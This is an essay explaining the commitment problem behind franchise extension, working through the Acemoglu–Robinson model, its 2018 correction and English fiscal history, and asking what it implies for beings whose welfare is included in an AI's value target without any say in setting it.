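# Extending the vote to make a promise credible, and what this implies for beings given concern but no vote in an AI's goals

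## Being cared about, having a vote, and relying on a promise

A government can look after people who have no part in governing. Suppose one ruler promises to feed the poor from the royal granary every winter, while the ruler of a neighbouring country lets the poor vote on the budget that fills the granary. In a good year, the poor may eat equally well in both countries. But when a ruler would like to spend the money on something else, the poor in the first country depend on their ruler still wanting to feed them, while in the second, anyone who wants to cut the grain has to win a vote in which the poor take part.

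Political economists have used this difference to explain why people who hold power sometimes give part of it away. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2000) argue that nineteenth-century elites gave poorer citizens the vote because they could not credibly promise future redistribution while keeping power themselves. A similar choice between a promise and a vote comes up in proposals for very powerful AI systems in which some beings would decide what the AI pursues, and others would have no say but would have their welfare included in its goals.

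### Concern-only admission and co-deciders

A being has concern-only admission when its welfare is one of the things to promote but its wishes carry no weight in the decision. A co-decider is a being whose wishes do carry weight. The poor have concern-only admission in the first country and are co-deciders in the second.

Consulting people does not make them co-deciders. The first ruler may ask the poor whether they prefer rye or barley, but their answers are only information about how to help them, which the ruler may use or ignore. The two terms describe who decides, not how well anyone lives. Richer citizens may outvote co-deciders every year, and a group without a vote may well eat better under a generous ruler.

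The same terms apply to an AI's value target, which specifies what the system should pursue and for whom. Designers could give pigs concern-only admission by writing into the target that the suffering of pigs is bad. Or they could make pigs co-deciders by having the AI work out what pigs want and giving those wants some weight in settling the target, though the results might be odd.

The question arises most plainly in coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man named Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A has done what Fred asked but failed to help him. Yudkowsky would have an AI carry this kind of correction much further. It would work out what people would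 want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and would act where those idealized wishes agree. The strength and clarity of the wishes would count as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong and settled wish among 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled preference among 60 per cent.

The extrapolation base is the set of beings whose idealized wishes go into this calculation. In a later article, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky includes all humans now alive in the base but leaves out other mammals. Their welfare counts if the idealized humans care about it, so they begin with concern-only admission at best. Yudkowsky also warns in the article that CEV is far too hard a goal for anyone's first attempt at advanced AI.

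An extrapolation base is self-amending if its initial members can add or remove members. In the 2004 proposal, the programmers start with living humanity and let the majority's idealized wishes decide whether chimpanzees should receive citizenship in a later round. Yudkowsky also accepts it as a real possibility that 80 per cent of humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20. People disagree about whom the first base should include, but anyone left out has to rely on what its members will want.

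### How a promise fails when both sides would gain from it

Relying on someone else's future choices is risky in a specific way, which economists call a commitment problem. A promise fails because the promiser will later be free to break it and will gain by doing so, and the other side knows this. Three conditions have to hold together:

1. The parties' interests diverge when the promise falls due, so that the promiser then does better by breaking it.
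2. The promiser still has discretion at that moment.
3. The other side cannot enforce the promise, either through a third party or by imposing a large enough cost of its own.

Suppose a ruler owns dry land that would yield ten extra sacks of grain if the peasants dug a channel to it. The peasants value the effort of digging at three sacks, and in spring the ruler promises them five from the harvest. If they dig and the ruler keeps the promise, the peasants end up two sacks ahead and the ruler five. But once the harvest is in, no court can enforce the promise and the two sides will have no further dealings, so the ruler keeps all ten sacks. The peasants can foresee this in spring. Digging would leave them three sacks worse off, so they don't dig, and neither side gains anything.

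Promising a larger payment does not make the promise more credible. Let Y be the extra harvest, c the cost of digging and s the promised payment. Both sides would gain from any s between c and Y. But in autumn the ruler keeps Y − s by paying and Y by defaulting, so the ruler does better by defaulting whenever s is positive, and the temptation grows with s.

If the ruler faced a penalty larger than s for defaulting, the ruler would pay in autumn, the peasants would dig in spring, and nobody would have to impose the penalty. This penalty is an example of a commitment device, an arrangement people make now to remove or penalize the option of breaking a promise later. The ruler gains five sacks from having one, and so should be willing to give up almost that much to get it. This is why a powerful party might ask for limits on its own power.

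It also distinguishes a commitment problem from ordinary lying. A liar profits from someone else's false belief. Here nobody believes anything false, so the problem would remain even if the peasants could read the ruler's mind. The ruler would gladly accept binding terms in spring, and loses because the peasants accurately forecast what the ruler will do later.

The ruler still prefers more grain to less, in autumn as in spring, but the circumstances have changed. In spring the prospect of payment could still get a channel built, and by autumn the channel already exists. The ruler can also afford to pay. If hail had destroyed the crop, the peasants would have suffered because the ruler was unable to pay, and insurance or a promise tied to the size of the harvest might have helped. Neither remedy helps when the ruler has enough grain to pay but prefers to keep it.

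### Time inconsistency

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott stated the problem in general form in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A plan is time-inconsistent if the policy that was best to announce at the start is no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes. One of their examples is a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built houses there, but once houses are there, the best policy is to protect them with costly dams and levees. Unless a law forbids it, people who foresee this will build there even if the government declares that it will never protect them, and the government will then build the dams.

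Their two-period model makes the source of the trouble visible. A government sets a policy π₁ and later a policy π₂. Citizens make decisions x₁ and later x₂, and a function S(x₁, x₂, π₁, π₂) measures how well society does. Citizens choose x₁ partly by looking ahead to π₂, so x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂), and their second decision is x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂). A government that waits until the second period chooses the best π₂ with x₁ already in the past. A government that could fix π₂ from the beginning would also take account of this term:

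∂X₁/∂π₂ × [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂X₂/∂x₁]

The first factor is how the expected later policy changes what citizens do now. The bracket is the value to society of that change, both directly and through the later decision x₂. Unless the product is zero, a government that waits chooses differently from one that commits, and society ends up worse off. In the grain example, x₁ is the digging, π₂ is the payment, and the ruler's own gain replaces S. By autumn the payment can no longer affect the digging, so the ruler no longer has a reason to make it.

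Kydland and Prescott assume that everyone agrees on S. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, finds it surprising that the difficulty arises even in a society of identical households, whereas anyone can see why people complain about a greedy despot. The first of the three conditions is therefore met if, once one side has acted, the other's best move differs from the one that would have made the action worthwhile, even when their goals are not opposed in general. The conflict between a ruler and the poor is simpler, since grain that one of them eats is lost to the other.

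Concern alone may not be enough to make a ruler keep a promise. Suppose the ruler in the grain example cares about the peasants, and values a sack they hold at 60 per cent of one in the barn. Handing over five sacks is then worth 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 8 to the ruler, and keeping everything is worth 10, so the ruler still defaults. In this simple version, only a ruler who values the peasants' grain at least as highly as the royal grain will keep the promise. Hunger would weaken this result, because the first sack matters more to a starving family than the tenth does to a king, but a ruler can care sincerely and a good deal about the peasants and still break the promise.

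### Reputation, and who can punish

The usual remedy is to deal with the same people repeatedly. Suppose the channel silts up each winter and the peasants have to dig it again every spring. They dig as long as the ruler has always paid, and never again after a default. A ruler who keeps paying gets five sacks a year indefinitely, while one who defaults gets ten sacks once and nothing afterwards. If a sack next year is worth δ sacks today, with δ between 0 and 1, paying is at least as good as defaulting when 5/(1 − δ) ≥ 10, so when δ is at least one half. A moderately patient ruler will therefore keep the promise even without a court to enforce it.

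This depends on whether the peasants can stay away. Suppose that after a default they can refuse to dig only in years when they manage to organize, which happens with probability q. In other years overseers drive them to the ditch and the ruler takes all ten sacks. Paying is then worthwhile for the ruler only if δ × q is at least one half. If the peasants can refuse only one year in four, the condition fails however patient the ruler is. They could settle for a smaller promise, which is easier to keep, but with δ at 0.9 the largest payment the ruler would honour is 0.9 × 0.25 × 10 = 2.25 sacks, which is less than the three sacks that digging costs them.

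Royal borrowing has involved both weaknesses, an impatient ruler and a creditor who cannot retaliate. The economic historian Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast (1989) discuss cases of both in seventeenth-century England. *Constitutions and Commitment* distinguishes two ways a ruler can make his promises believable: by building a record of responsible behaviour, or by submitting to rules that leave no room for breaking agreements. North and Weingast find the first very rare. A king at war, with his survival in doubt, cares little about what lenders will think in ten years, so δ in the example falls sharply just when the treasury is empty.

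Creditors can also lose their power over a ruler when he stops needing them. Medieval kings mostly honoured their debts, but several large confiscations came after a second, more plentiful source of funds appeared. Edward I of England seized the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale. The king need not have become less patient, because the threat to stop lending no longer deterred him.

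### A promise with no one above it

Private parties who distrust each other can sign a contract and rely on a court to enforce it. Daron Acemoglu's *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) explains that rulers can't do the same, because the state is the enforcer of last resort and whoever controls it would have to enforce the contract against themselves. This is an obstacle to applying an idea of the economist Ronald Coase to politics. On the political version of his idea, if bargaining costs nothing, people should agree on efficient policies whoever holds power and settle among themselves how to divide the gains, but such bargains also need enforcement.

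The Stuart kings of England behaved accordingly. In 1617 James I borrowed just under £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. When the loan came due, he paid the interest but refused to return the principal and demanded a renewal. The lenders then went several years without interest and did not get the principal back until 1628. Judges offered little protection because the king could remove them, and the Crown dismissed two chief justices, Coke and Crew, for ruling against it. Part of the reason for the Crown's conduct was that it was short of money. In 1617 it had revenue of £450,000 and spent £486,000, so its creditors faced both an inability to pay and a commitment problem. But North and Weingast also describe a promise that James could have kept at no expense. He offered the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to sell only a fixed number. He then sold more and cut the price,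 which had fallen to £220 by 1622.

After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, in which Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary, the Crown needed Parliament's assent to change the terms of a loan. Judges kept their posts as long as they behaved properly. The Crown's opponents had also deposed two kings in forty years, which gave the threat of removal some credibility. In return, Parliament agreed to vote enough taxes to run the government, which removed much of the motive for default. The settlement thus addressed all three conditions: the king's interest in breaking his word, his discretion to do so, and his creditors' helplessness.

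Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on long-term government loans fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to 3 per cent in the 1730s. The war with France explains why the government wanted to borrow so much, but heavier borrowing would normally push rates up. North and Weingast interpret the falling rates as a sign that lenders saw less risk.

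It is less certain how much of this the settlement caused. Lenders were still charging 14 per cent five years after it, so they seem to have waited to see whether the new rules held, and a good record helped persuade them. The later Stuarts had also raised more than a million pounds before they stopped payment on it in 1672. In *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, Gary Cox (2012) takes up the wider dispute over whether the settlement altered the course of politics or merely put in order changes that had already taken place.

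Some support for the mechanism comes from a laboratory experiment, which avoids the problem of separating the effects of a war from those of a constitution. In *The Political Coase Theorem*, by Sebastian Galiani, Gustavo Torrens and Maria Lucia Yanguas, groups with more ways to commit reached better outcomes overall, even when players had to redistribute political power to use them.

In the English case, the promise that became believable was made to people with wealth, who could block a default because Parliament represented them. A labourer with no vote and no government bonds had no comparable power over king or Parliament. If the two agreed to neglect him, the new constitution gave him no means of stopping them.

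Many groups are in that labourer's position, and some of the beings designers might include in an AI's value target would be too. If those who decide care about such a group today, but the group has no vote and can rarely or never punish a broken promise, what reason does it have to expect the concern to last, and can anything short of a vote give it one?

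## The Acemoglu–Robinson model step by step

Acemoglu and Robinson start with a poor majority that can only occasionally punish a broken promise. In most years the poor are too disorganized to threaten anyone, but sometimes a war or a slump gives them the chance to overthrow the government. They then hold de facto power, which comes from what a group can do regardless of the rules, such as revolting or striking. The elite holds de jure power, which the rules assign, every year.

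During a crisis, the elite would pay a good deal to avoid a revolution, but because of the commitment problem it can't credibly promise to keep paying afterwards. Extending the vote gives the poor de jure power, meaning power held by law, which lasts after the crisis ends. The model specifies when the elite has to extend the vote to prevent a revolution and when payments are enough.

### The economy and the order of moves

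A share λ of the population is poor and the rest belongs to the elite. Each poor person owns hₚ units of capital (land, equipment and skills), and each member of the elite owns hᵣ. The average holding is H = λhₚ + (1 − λ)hᵣ. If 80 per cent of people are poor and own 1 unit each, and members of the elite own 11 units each, then H = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 11 = 3.

People can use their capital in the market, where a unit earns A, or at home, where it earns a smaller amount B that the state cannot tax. In this example, A is 1 and B is 0.6. The state levies a flat tax at rate τ on market income and pays out the revenue in equal shares, so a person with h units in the market receives (1 − τ)Ah + τAH. The poor gain from any such tax because each pays tax on 1 unit and receives the tax on 3 units, the average holding H.

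Home production limits the tax rate. If the tax leaves people with less than B per unit of capital in the market, they move their capital into home production and the revenue disappears. The highest workable rate is therefore (A − B)/A, or 40 per cent in the example. At that rate a poor person's income rises from 1 to 1.8 and a rich person's falls from 11 to 7.8.

Each period has a probability q of being a crisis, when revolt is feasible, regardless of what happened in the period before. All other periods are calm. Any revolution the poor attempt succeeds. The elite then loses everything, and the poor share a fraction μ of the economy's former output in every later period. In the example, μ is 0.4 if the revolution happens in a crisis. In a calm period μ is zero, so nobody revolts.

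Each period then runs as follows:

1. Everyone learns whether there is a crisis.
2. The elite decides whether to extend the vote. If it keeps power, it sets the tax.
3. The poor decide whether to revolt. If they have the vote and do not revolt, they set the tax.
4. People choose where to use their capital, and incomes arrive.

The poor see the current tax before they decide whether to revolt, so the elite cannot cheat them of this period's transfer. But the poor have to guess what every later transfer will be.

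To simplify the model, Acemoglu and Robinson assume that each side cares only about its own income, that the poor act as one player, and that the poor never lose the vote once they have it. The usual worry about revolutions is that each person would rather let others do the fighting. They answer that the winners can deny a share of the spoils to anyone who stayed home. They set aside the further problem that people may stay home because they expect everyone else to.

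Acemoglu and Robinson also look for a Markov perfect equilibrium. Each side's plan must be its best reply to the other's in every situation that could arise, and it may depend only on the current state, meaning whether there is a crisis and who holds power. So the elite never pays just because it promised to earlier, and the poor never revolt just to punish a broken promise.

### What each outcome is worth

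We compare outcomes by adding up a person's income over all periods, discounting the future by δ as in the grain example. A steady income of y per period is then worth y/(1 − δ), or 10y when δ = 0.9.

A poor person who never receives a transfer earns Ahₚ in every period, which is worth 10. Revolt is worth

μAH / [λ(1 − δ)] = (0.4 × 3) / (0.8 × 0.1) = 15,

because the surviving output is split among the poor alone. In a democracy the poor are the majority and vote for the highest workable tax in every period, so a poor person receives

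[Bhₚ + (A − B)H] / (1 − δ) = (0.6 + 1.2) / 0.1 = 18.

Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the poor prefer democracy to revolution, and revolution to being ignored. If the poor preferred revolution to democracy, even giving them the vote would not prevent a revolution, and if they would rather be ignored than revolt, the elite would have nothing to fear.

The remaining case is an elite that keeps power and buys peace. The most it can do is to set the tax at the ceiling whenever there is a crisis. In calm periods it will set the tax at zero, whatever it said during the last crisis. For a poor person living through a crisis, this is worth

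[Bhₚ + (A − B)H − δ(1 − q)(A − B)(H − hₚ)] / (1 − δ).

The first two terms are the income of a poor person in a democracy. The third subtracts the transfers that person will not receive in calm periods. Each missing transfer is worth 0.8, a fraction 1 − q of future periods will be calm, and the whole discounted future counts as much as nine present periods. The deduction is therefore 0.8 × 9 × (1 − q) = 7.2 × (1 − q), which leaves 10.8 + 7.2q.

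The poor compare the value of the elite's best promise with the 15 they can get by revolting. The two are equal when the share of periods with a crisis is at a threshold q*, here 4.2/7.2, or about 0.58. If crises come in one period out of ten, the promise is worth 11.5, and the poor would revolt. If they come in eight periods out of ten, it is worth 16.6, and transfers are enough to prevent a revolt.

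For a member of the elite, a future without taxes is worth 110, democracy 78 and revolution nothing. When q is 0.1, the elite therefore extends the vote, giving up 32 to avoid losing everything. When q is 0.8, it keeps power and does not have to pay the maximum tax. A tax of about 30 per cent in each crisis brings the poor up to 15, enough that they have no reason to revolt, and leaves each rich person with 90.

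The elite would also like to pay that price when q is 0.1. If it could bind itself to a 25 per cent tax in every period, calm or not, a poor person would have a steady income of 1.5, worth exactly as much as revolt, and a rich person would have 9, worth 90. With a slightly higher tax, both sides would prefer this to revolution, and the elite would be almost 12 better off than in a democracy. But the elite cannot bind itself, and it would cut the tax to zero in the first calm period. It ends up conceding democracy, which gives the poor more than they could have taken by force, because it has no way to deliver a smaller lasting concession.

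### Why a more frequent threat can mean fewer votes

In Proposition 1, Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that the elite responds to a crisis by extending the vote if q is below q*, and by making temporary transfers if q is above it. When q is high, the poor are well organized and can threaten the government nearly all the time. Yet they settle for transfers, because they can also enforce a promise nearly all the time. The elite will pay them next year because it will probably still fear them. Poor people who are dangerous only once in a decade cannot count on future transfers, so they hold out for something that will last.

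Acemoglu and Robinson apply the model to a puzzle about nineteenth-century Europe. Germany had the largest left-wing party on the continent, the Social Democrats, and a strong labour movement. Britain and France had no socialist party as strong, and their trade unions had little influence. If pressure produces votes, German workers should have gained power first. Instead, Britain and France extended the franchise, while in Germany Chancellor Otto von Bismarck built a welfare state and left a Prussian oligarchy in charge. In the model, German workers posed a threat so regularly that they could believe promises of future benefits without controlling the government.

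This reading is suggestive, but it covers only one country and doesn't fit the model neatly. German men over 25 could vote in national elections after 1870. Acemoglu and Robinson still class the regime as undemocratic because landlords controlled voting in the countryside and the parliament could neither appoint ministers nor discuss foreign policy. In their closing remarks, they also observe that social security entitlements are harder to cut than other transfers, and they wonder whether some governments introduced them for that reason. If that was true of Bismarck's programme, workers may have trusted it because its design made it hard to cut, and their capacity for unrest would explain less of that trust.

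Germany did become a democracy in 1919, after military collapse and the threat of revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson account for the delay by letting inequality change over time. In an extended version of the model, investment has a fixed cost that the rich can afford and the poor cannot, so the gap between them widens in every calm period. A wider gap raises the value of revolt faster than it raises the value of occasional transfers. If the rich in the example each had 16 units of capital instead of 11, revolt would be worth 20 and q* would rise from 0.58 to about 0.81. An elite facing crises in seven periods out of ten could then no longer prevent revolt with transfers, as it could at the lower level of inequality.

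Early transfers can also prevent this. If they enable the poor to afford to invest, both groups grow richer at the same pace, the temptation to revolt stops increasing, and the elite may keep power indefinitely. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that South Korea and Taiwan followed this path. Fear of communist revolution led South Korea to redistribute half its farmland in 1949 and Taiwan about a quarter between 1949 and 1953. Both societies were fairly equal afterwards, and neither democratized until much later.

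The outcome also depends on how much the vote can deliver. If home production earned 0.8 per unit, the highest workable tax would be 20 per cent and democracy would be worth only 14 to a poor person. The poor would then revolt even if the elite offered them the vote. They would also revolt if revolution were less destructive. If half of output survived, revolt would be worth 18.75, more than democracy could provide.

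### The correction to Proposition 1

In 2018 Acemoglu and Robinson issued a correction to Proposition 1. The worked example shows where the original result breaks down.

Suppose that q is 0.25 and that the elite plans to extend the vote at every crisis, as the proposition requires. A crisis arrives, and the elite tries something else. It pays the maximum transfer this once and keeps power. The poor now have to ask what will happen next time. If they expect the elite to return to its plan, they will have the vote at the next crisis, in four periods on average. Let X be the value of their position from the next period onwards. With probability q they face a crisis and gain democracy, worth 18. Otherwise they earn 1 and are back where they were, so

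X = 18q + (1 − q)(1 + 0.9X), which gives X = (1 + 17q) / (0.1 + 0.9q).

Accepting the transfer is worth 1.8 + 0.9X to the poor, or about 16.3 when q is 0.25. Revolt is worth 15, so they accept. The elite gains too, since it pays no more this period than it would in a democracy, and then nothing until the next crisis. It will therefore abandon the plan of always extending the vote.

The elite also cannot settle on never extending the vote. If the poor expect nothing except transfers in crises, their position is worth 12.6 and they revolt. They will wait if they believe the vote is coming at the next crisis, but when that crisis comes, the elite has the same reason to delay again.

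| Chance of a crisis, q | Transfers in every crisis, never the vote | One transfer now, the vote at the next crisis | Outcome when revolt is worth 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.5 | 14.6 | The elite extends the vote at the first crisis |
| 0.25 | 12.6 | 16.3 | Neither fixed plan survives |
| 0.5 | 14.4 | 17.3 | Neither fixed plan survives |
| 0.8 | 16.6 | 17.8 | The elite pays in crises and keeps power |

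The model has no equilibrium of the kind Proposition 1 describes, in which each side follows a definite plan, when q is between about 0.12 and q*, which is about 0.58. The lower value is where 1.8 + 0.9X reaches 15.

There is still an equilibrium in which both sides choose at random. With q at 0.25, the elite extends the vote in about 36 per cent of crises and offers the maximum transfer in the rest. That transfer leaves the poor indifferent between taking the money and revolting. They revolt against about 8 per cent of the offers, which is just enough to stop the elite from always offering money. Revolution breaks out in roughly one crisis in twenty, whereas in the original result it never happens. As q rises from 0.12 to 0.58, the chance that a crisis brings the vote falls steadily from certainty to zero. More frequent threats therefore still make the vote less likely, but without the sharp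 switch in the original result.

### Granting some representation instead of all or none

The gap exists because the vote is worth 18 to the poor, when 15 would have satisfied them. The extra 3 makes it attractive to wait for the next crisis. If the elite could grant a weaker form of representation worth exactly 15, the poor would accept waiting for it only when q was at least 0.58. Transfers alone are enough at those values of q, so the gap would close.

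*Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2020), a comment on the correction, takes up this possibility. A model of this kind had already appeared in an appendix to *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2017). In the model, an elite and a majority divide a fixed sum in every period. The elite can grant the majority any level of representation ρ between 0 and 1, where ρ is the probability that the majority, rather than the elite, decides the division in a given period. Revolution permanently destroys a fraction κ of the sum.

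If κ is at least δ(1 − q), transfers in crises will prevent revolt and the elite grants no representation. Otherwise it grants the smallest amount that keeps the peace, which is

ρ = 1 − κ / [δ(1 − q)].

With δ at 0.9 and κ at 0.4, the majority decides about half the time when q is 0.1, about 37 per cent of the time when q is 0.3, and 11 per cent of the time when q is 0.5. It never decides when q is above 0.56. This result does not require anyone to randomize. Among groups that receive some representation, the average share of the sum does not depend on q, because better-organized groups extract more by threatening revolt and receive correspondingly less through representation.

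Dower and colleagues looked for this pattern in the Russian Empire. In 1864 Tsar Alexander II created elected district assemblies called zemstva, which could levy taxes and spend money on schools and health care. The law fixed the peasants' share of seats, which varied widely across some 360 districts. The researchers compared these shares with records of peasant unrest from 1851 to 1863. Because the records are patchy and unrest may depend on how officials treated a district, they isolated the part of the unrest that they could trace to the past extent of serfdom or to religious divisions. Peasants received a smaller share of seats where unrest had been more frequent, as the model predicts.

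A second test went against the theory. Where peasants had no assembly, the authorities should have had to buy them off directly, so unrest should have increased public spending more there than in districts with assemblies. The researchers measured spending by the growth in rural schools between 1860 and 1880 and found the opposite. Officials may therefore have had other reasons for giving rebellious districts fewer seats. Dower and colleagues think it plausible that officials feared people there would use the institutions of local government to organize more unrest. The seat shares fit the theory's prediction, but the school data provide no evidence that officials were solving a commitment problem.

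### What changes if the poor remember

In the grain example, repeated dealings kept the ruler honest as long as the peasants had frequent enough chances to refuse to dig. The poor might try something similar by threatening to revolt at the next crisis unless the elite keeps up its payments in the calm periods before it. Plans that depend only on the current state can't include this threat, so in an appendix Acemoglu and Robinson consider plans that also depend on what happened earlier.

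Remembering past defaults helps the poor, but they cannot make full use of it. An elite that has stopped paying can wait for the next crisis and then extend the vote. The poor prefer democracy to revolution, so they will accept the vote whatever the elite did earlier. They therefore cannot credibly threaten to revolt over past defaults once the elite offers the vote, and democracy is the worst punishment the elite can face for breaking its word.

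Whether the prospect of conceding the vote at the next crisis deters the elite from breaking its promise depends on how soon that crisis is likely to come. In the worked example, when the chance of a crisis in each period, q, is 0.2, the elite can keep the peace with a tax of 40 per cent in crises and 19 per cent in calm periods. In a calm period, continuing this arrangement is worth 91.7 to a rich person, while stopping and conceding the vote at the next crisis is worth 89.4, so the promise holds. When q is 0.1, continuing a similar arrangement is worth 91.5 and stopping is worth 94.8, because the rich can expect a long run of untaxed years before the next crisis. The elite would therefore break the promise. The threshold between the two outcomes, which Acemoglu and Robinson call q**, is about 0.15 in this example.

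That is well below 0.58, so the choice between the two kinds of plan greatly affects how often the elite needs to give up power. If millions of people can coordinate to remember a default for years and punish it together at the first opportunity, promises without votes are credible over a much wider range. Even then, a group whose opportunities are rare enough will settle only for the vote.

### Repression and partial concessions

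In the 2000 model, the elite cannot put down a revolt. A companion model in *Democratization or Repression?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 1999) includes both repression and a middle class. The elite can repress the poor, extend the vote to everyone, or extend it only to the middle class, which would vote for some redistribution but less than the poor want.

When everyone knows how strong the regime is, its strength determines its choice. A tough regime represses, since it loses nothing by doing so. A flexible one could also defeat a revolution, but it loses less by making the smaller concession, and the poor accept because they know they would lose a fight. A weak regime cannot defeat a revolution and has to give everyone the vote.

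The smaller concession can provoke a revolt when the poor cannot tell a flexible regime from a weak one. Suppose they would gain 5 by revolting against a weak regime and lose 2 by revolting against a flexible one, while the concession is worth 1. If they think the regime equally likely to be weak or flexible, they gain 1.5 on average by revolting, so they reject the concession. An elite that fears this reaction may have to choose between repression and full democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson see an example in Argentina in 1912, where the leaders of the unrest came mainly from the urban middle classes but the elite did not limit its concession to them.

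Acemoglu and Robinson also find that repression is more likely where inequality is greater, because democracy then costs the rich more. In the 2000 model, greater inequality makes transfers less adequate, so the elite is more likely to extend the vote. An elite with a strong army may instead respond with repression.

### Groups that can never revolt

In the worked example, the poor can expect to get the vote eventually as long as q is above zero, because the elite will have to extend it when a crisis comes, even if crises are very rare. With q at 0.1, a poor person in a calm period waits ten periods for the vote on average, and the prospect of getting it raises the value of the person's position from 10 to 13.8. With q at 0.01, the average wait is a hundred periods and the value is 10.7.

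When q is zero, the crisis never comes. The elite sets the tax at zero in every period because nobody can punish it for doing so. It also has no reason to extend the vote, since its only benefit from doing so was protection from revolt. Each poor person receives 10, the payoff when the elite concedes nothing. The surprising result that a rare threat can win a group more than a frequent one therefore does not extend to a group that never poses a threat, which wins nothing.

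The elite can safely ignore a group that is able to revolt, even in a crisis, if a revolution would leave that group worse off. In the example, this is true of the poor if less than about 27 per cent of output would survive a revolution. It is also true if the rich own fewer than 6 units of capital each, because there is then too little to seize.

Even if such a group remembers every broken promise, the elite loses nothing by breaking the next one. If the elite cares only about its own income, as it does throughout the model, the group gets neither transfers nor votes.

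## What makes a vote harder to withdraw than a promise

In the worked example, the poor refuse the elite's promise of transfers because they expect the elite to stop paying in the first calm period. But the elite would also like its power back then, so the vote solves the commitment problem only if taking the vote away is harder than cutting a payment.

In their 2000 model, Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can rescind the vote once the elite has extended it. They admit in a footnote that coups happen, but argue that once people have the vote and have formed political parties, it is relatively hard for any group to exclude them. They add in the same footnote that giving the vote to only some of the poor has no value as a commitment unless the poor then make up a majority of voters.

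### How long the vote has to last

The argument doesn't need a vote that lasts forever. Suppose that the poor receive the vote in a crisis, but that in each later period they lose it for good with probability r. They get 1.8 now. From the next period they have either the vote again, worth V, or the life of people the elite ignores, worth 10:

V = 1.8 + 0.9[(1 − r)V + 10r], which gives V = (1.8 + 9r) / (0.1 + 0.9r).

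V falls from 18 when r is zero to 15, the value of revolt, when r is one in fifteen. If crises come once in ten periods and the poor can win the vote back at the next one, they will accept a risk of about one in seven of losing it in each period. A vote that is likely to last a decade or two can therefore prevent a revolution that temporary transfers would not.

An elite in power can end transfers by changing the tax. To withdraw the vote, it has to act against people who by then control at least part of the government. How much harder this is depends on what the new voters can do to resist, which varies a good deal between countries.

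### Why the new voters may need a majority

In the worked example, 80 of every 100 people are poor and 20 are rich. If 15 of those 80 receive the vote, they cast 15 of the 35 votes, and the rich majority keeps the tax at zero. If 25 receive it, they cast 25 of the 45 votes and set the tax at 40 per cent. The state pays equal shares to everyone, so the 55 poor people who still have no vote gain as much as the 25 who do. Those 55 benefit because, in the model, the state cannot direct transfers to particular people. If the 25 could pay only themselves, nothing in the model would lead them to share with the other 55.

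Britain's early reforms left most men without the vote. According to the Open University's *Parliamentary reform*, the Reform Act of 1832 raised the electorate of England and Wales from around 366,000 to around 650,000, or about 18 per cent of adult men. *Dynamic Enfranchisement* (Jack and Lagunoff, 2003) puts the United Kingdom's electorate at 2 per cent of the whole population in 1830, 3.5 per cent after 1832, 7.7 per cent after 1867 and 15 per cent after 1884. Adult men were roughly a quarter of the population, so most of them could not vote until 1884. If the elite's commitment is believable only when a poor majority can vote, the 1832 act did not commit the elite to anything for labourers, though it may have reassured the middle class.

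The number of voters can also be a misleading guide to how power is shared. Prussia gave the vote to most citizens in 1849 but divided them into three classes by the taxes they paid, and gave each class equal weight. Jack and Lagunoff report that the top class contained about 3.5 per cent of the population and the bottom one about 85 per cent, so the large majority in the bottom class together held only a third of the voting power.

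The majority condition is strict because the median voter in the model decides everything, so a minority has no influence. In the model by Dower and colleagues, by contrast, a 30 per cent chance of deciding a given year's budget is worth something to a group. A minority of voters may also be able to use the influence it has to gain more.

### De jure and de facto power

Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, trace de facto power to wealth, weapons and the ability to act together. A crowd that extracts the vote during a crisis turns this power, which may be temporary, into de jure power. The footnote about parties relies on the reverse process, in which voters form organizations that make the vote harder to take away. On this account, a vote is durable because it helps create the de facto power that defends it, and a vote that creates no such power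 is protected only by law.

The 1832 act can be used to test whether representation builds organization. It abolished the separate representation of 56 boroughs, halved that of another 30, and gave some of the seats to counties and growing towns. *Can Democratic Reforms Promote Political Activism?* (Aidt and Leon-Ablan, 2025) compares the areas that gained representation with those that lost it, using differences that did not depend on how active people already were. Areas that gained representation sent more petitions to Parliament afterwards, partly because civil society groups mobilized more people, while areas that lost it sent fewer. Aidt and Leon-Ablan conclude that reform and activism reinforced each other, so the 1832 act set England and Wales on a path towards further reform.

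These results support only part of the footnote's argument, because signing a petition is much easier than stopping an army. They suggest that representation encourages people to organize, but they don't show that organized people can keep their representation against an elite determined to remove it. The fall in petitioning is also worrying, because people who become less active after losing representation will find it harder to resist the next loss.

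### When the elite can take power back

In *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000), a companion model that they published in 2001, the elite can reverse democracy by a coup. A coup always succeeds, but the disruption destroys part of everyone's income in the period when it happens. In a recession there is less income to lose, so coups are cheaper then. The poor, who hold power, set the tax first, and the rich then decide whether to strike. They do so if

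tax avoided now + discounted value of ruling later instead of living in a democracy > income the coup destroys.

In the worked example, we can assume for simplicity that the elite rules untaxed forever after a coup. Democracy costs each rich person 3.2 per period, so a coup is worth 32 to each of them. If a coup would destroy more than that, the poor can tax at the maximum rate without provoking one.

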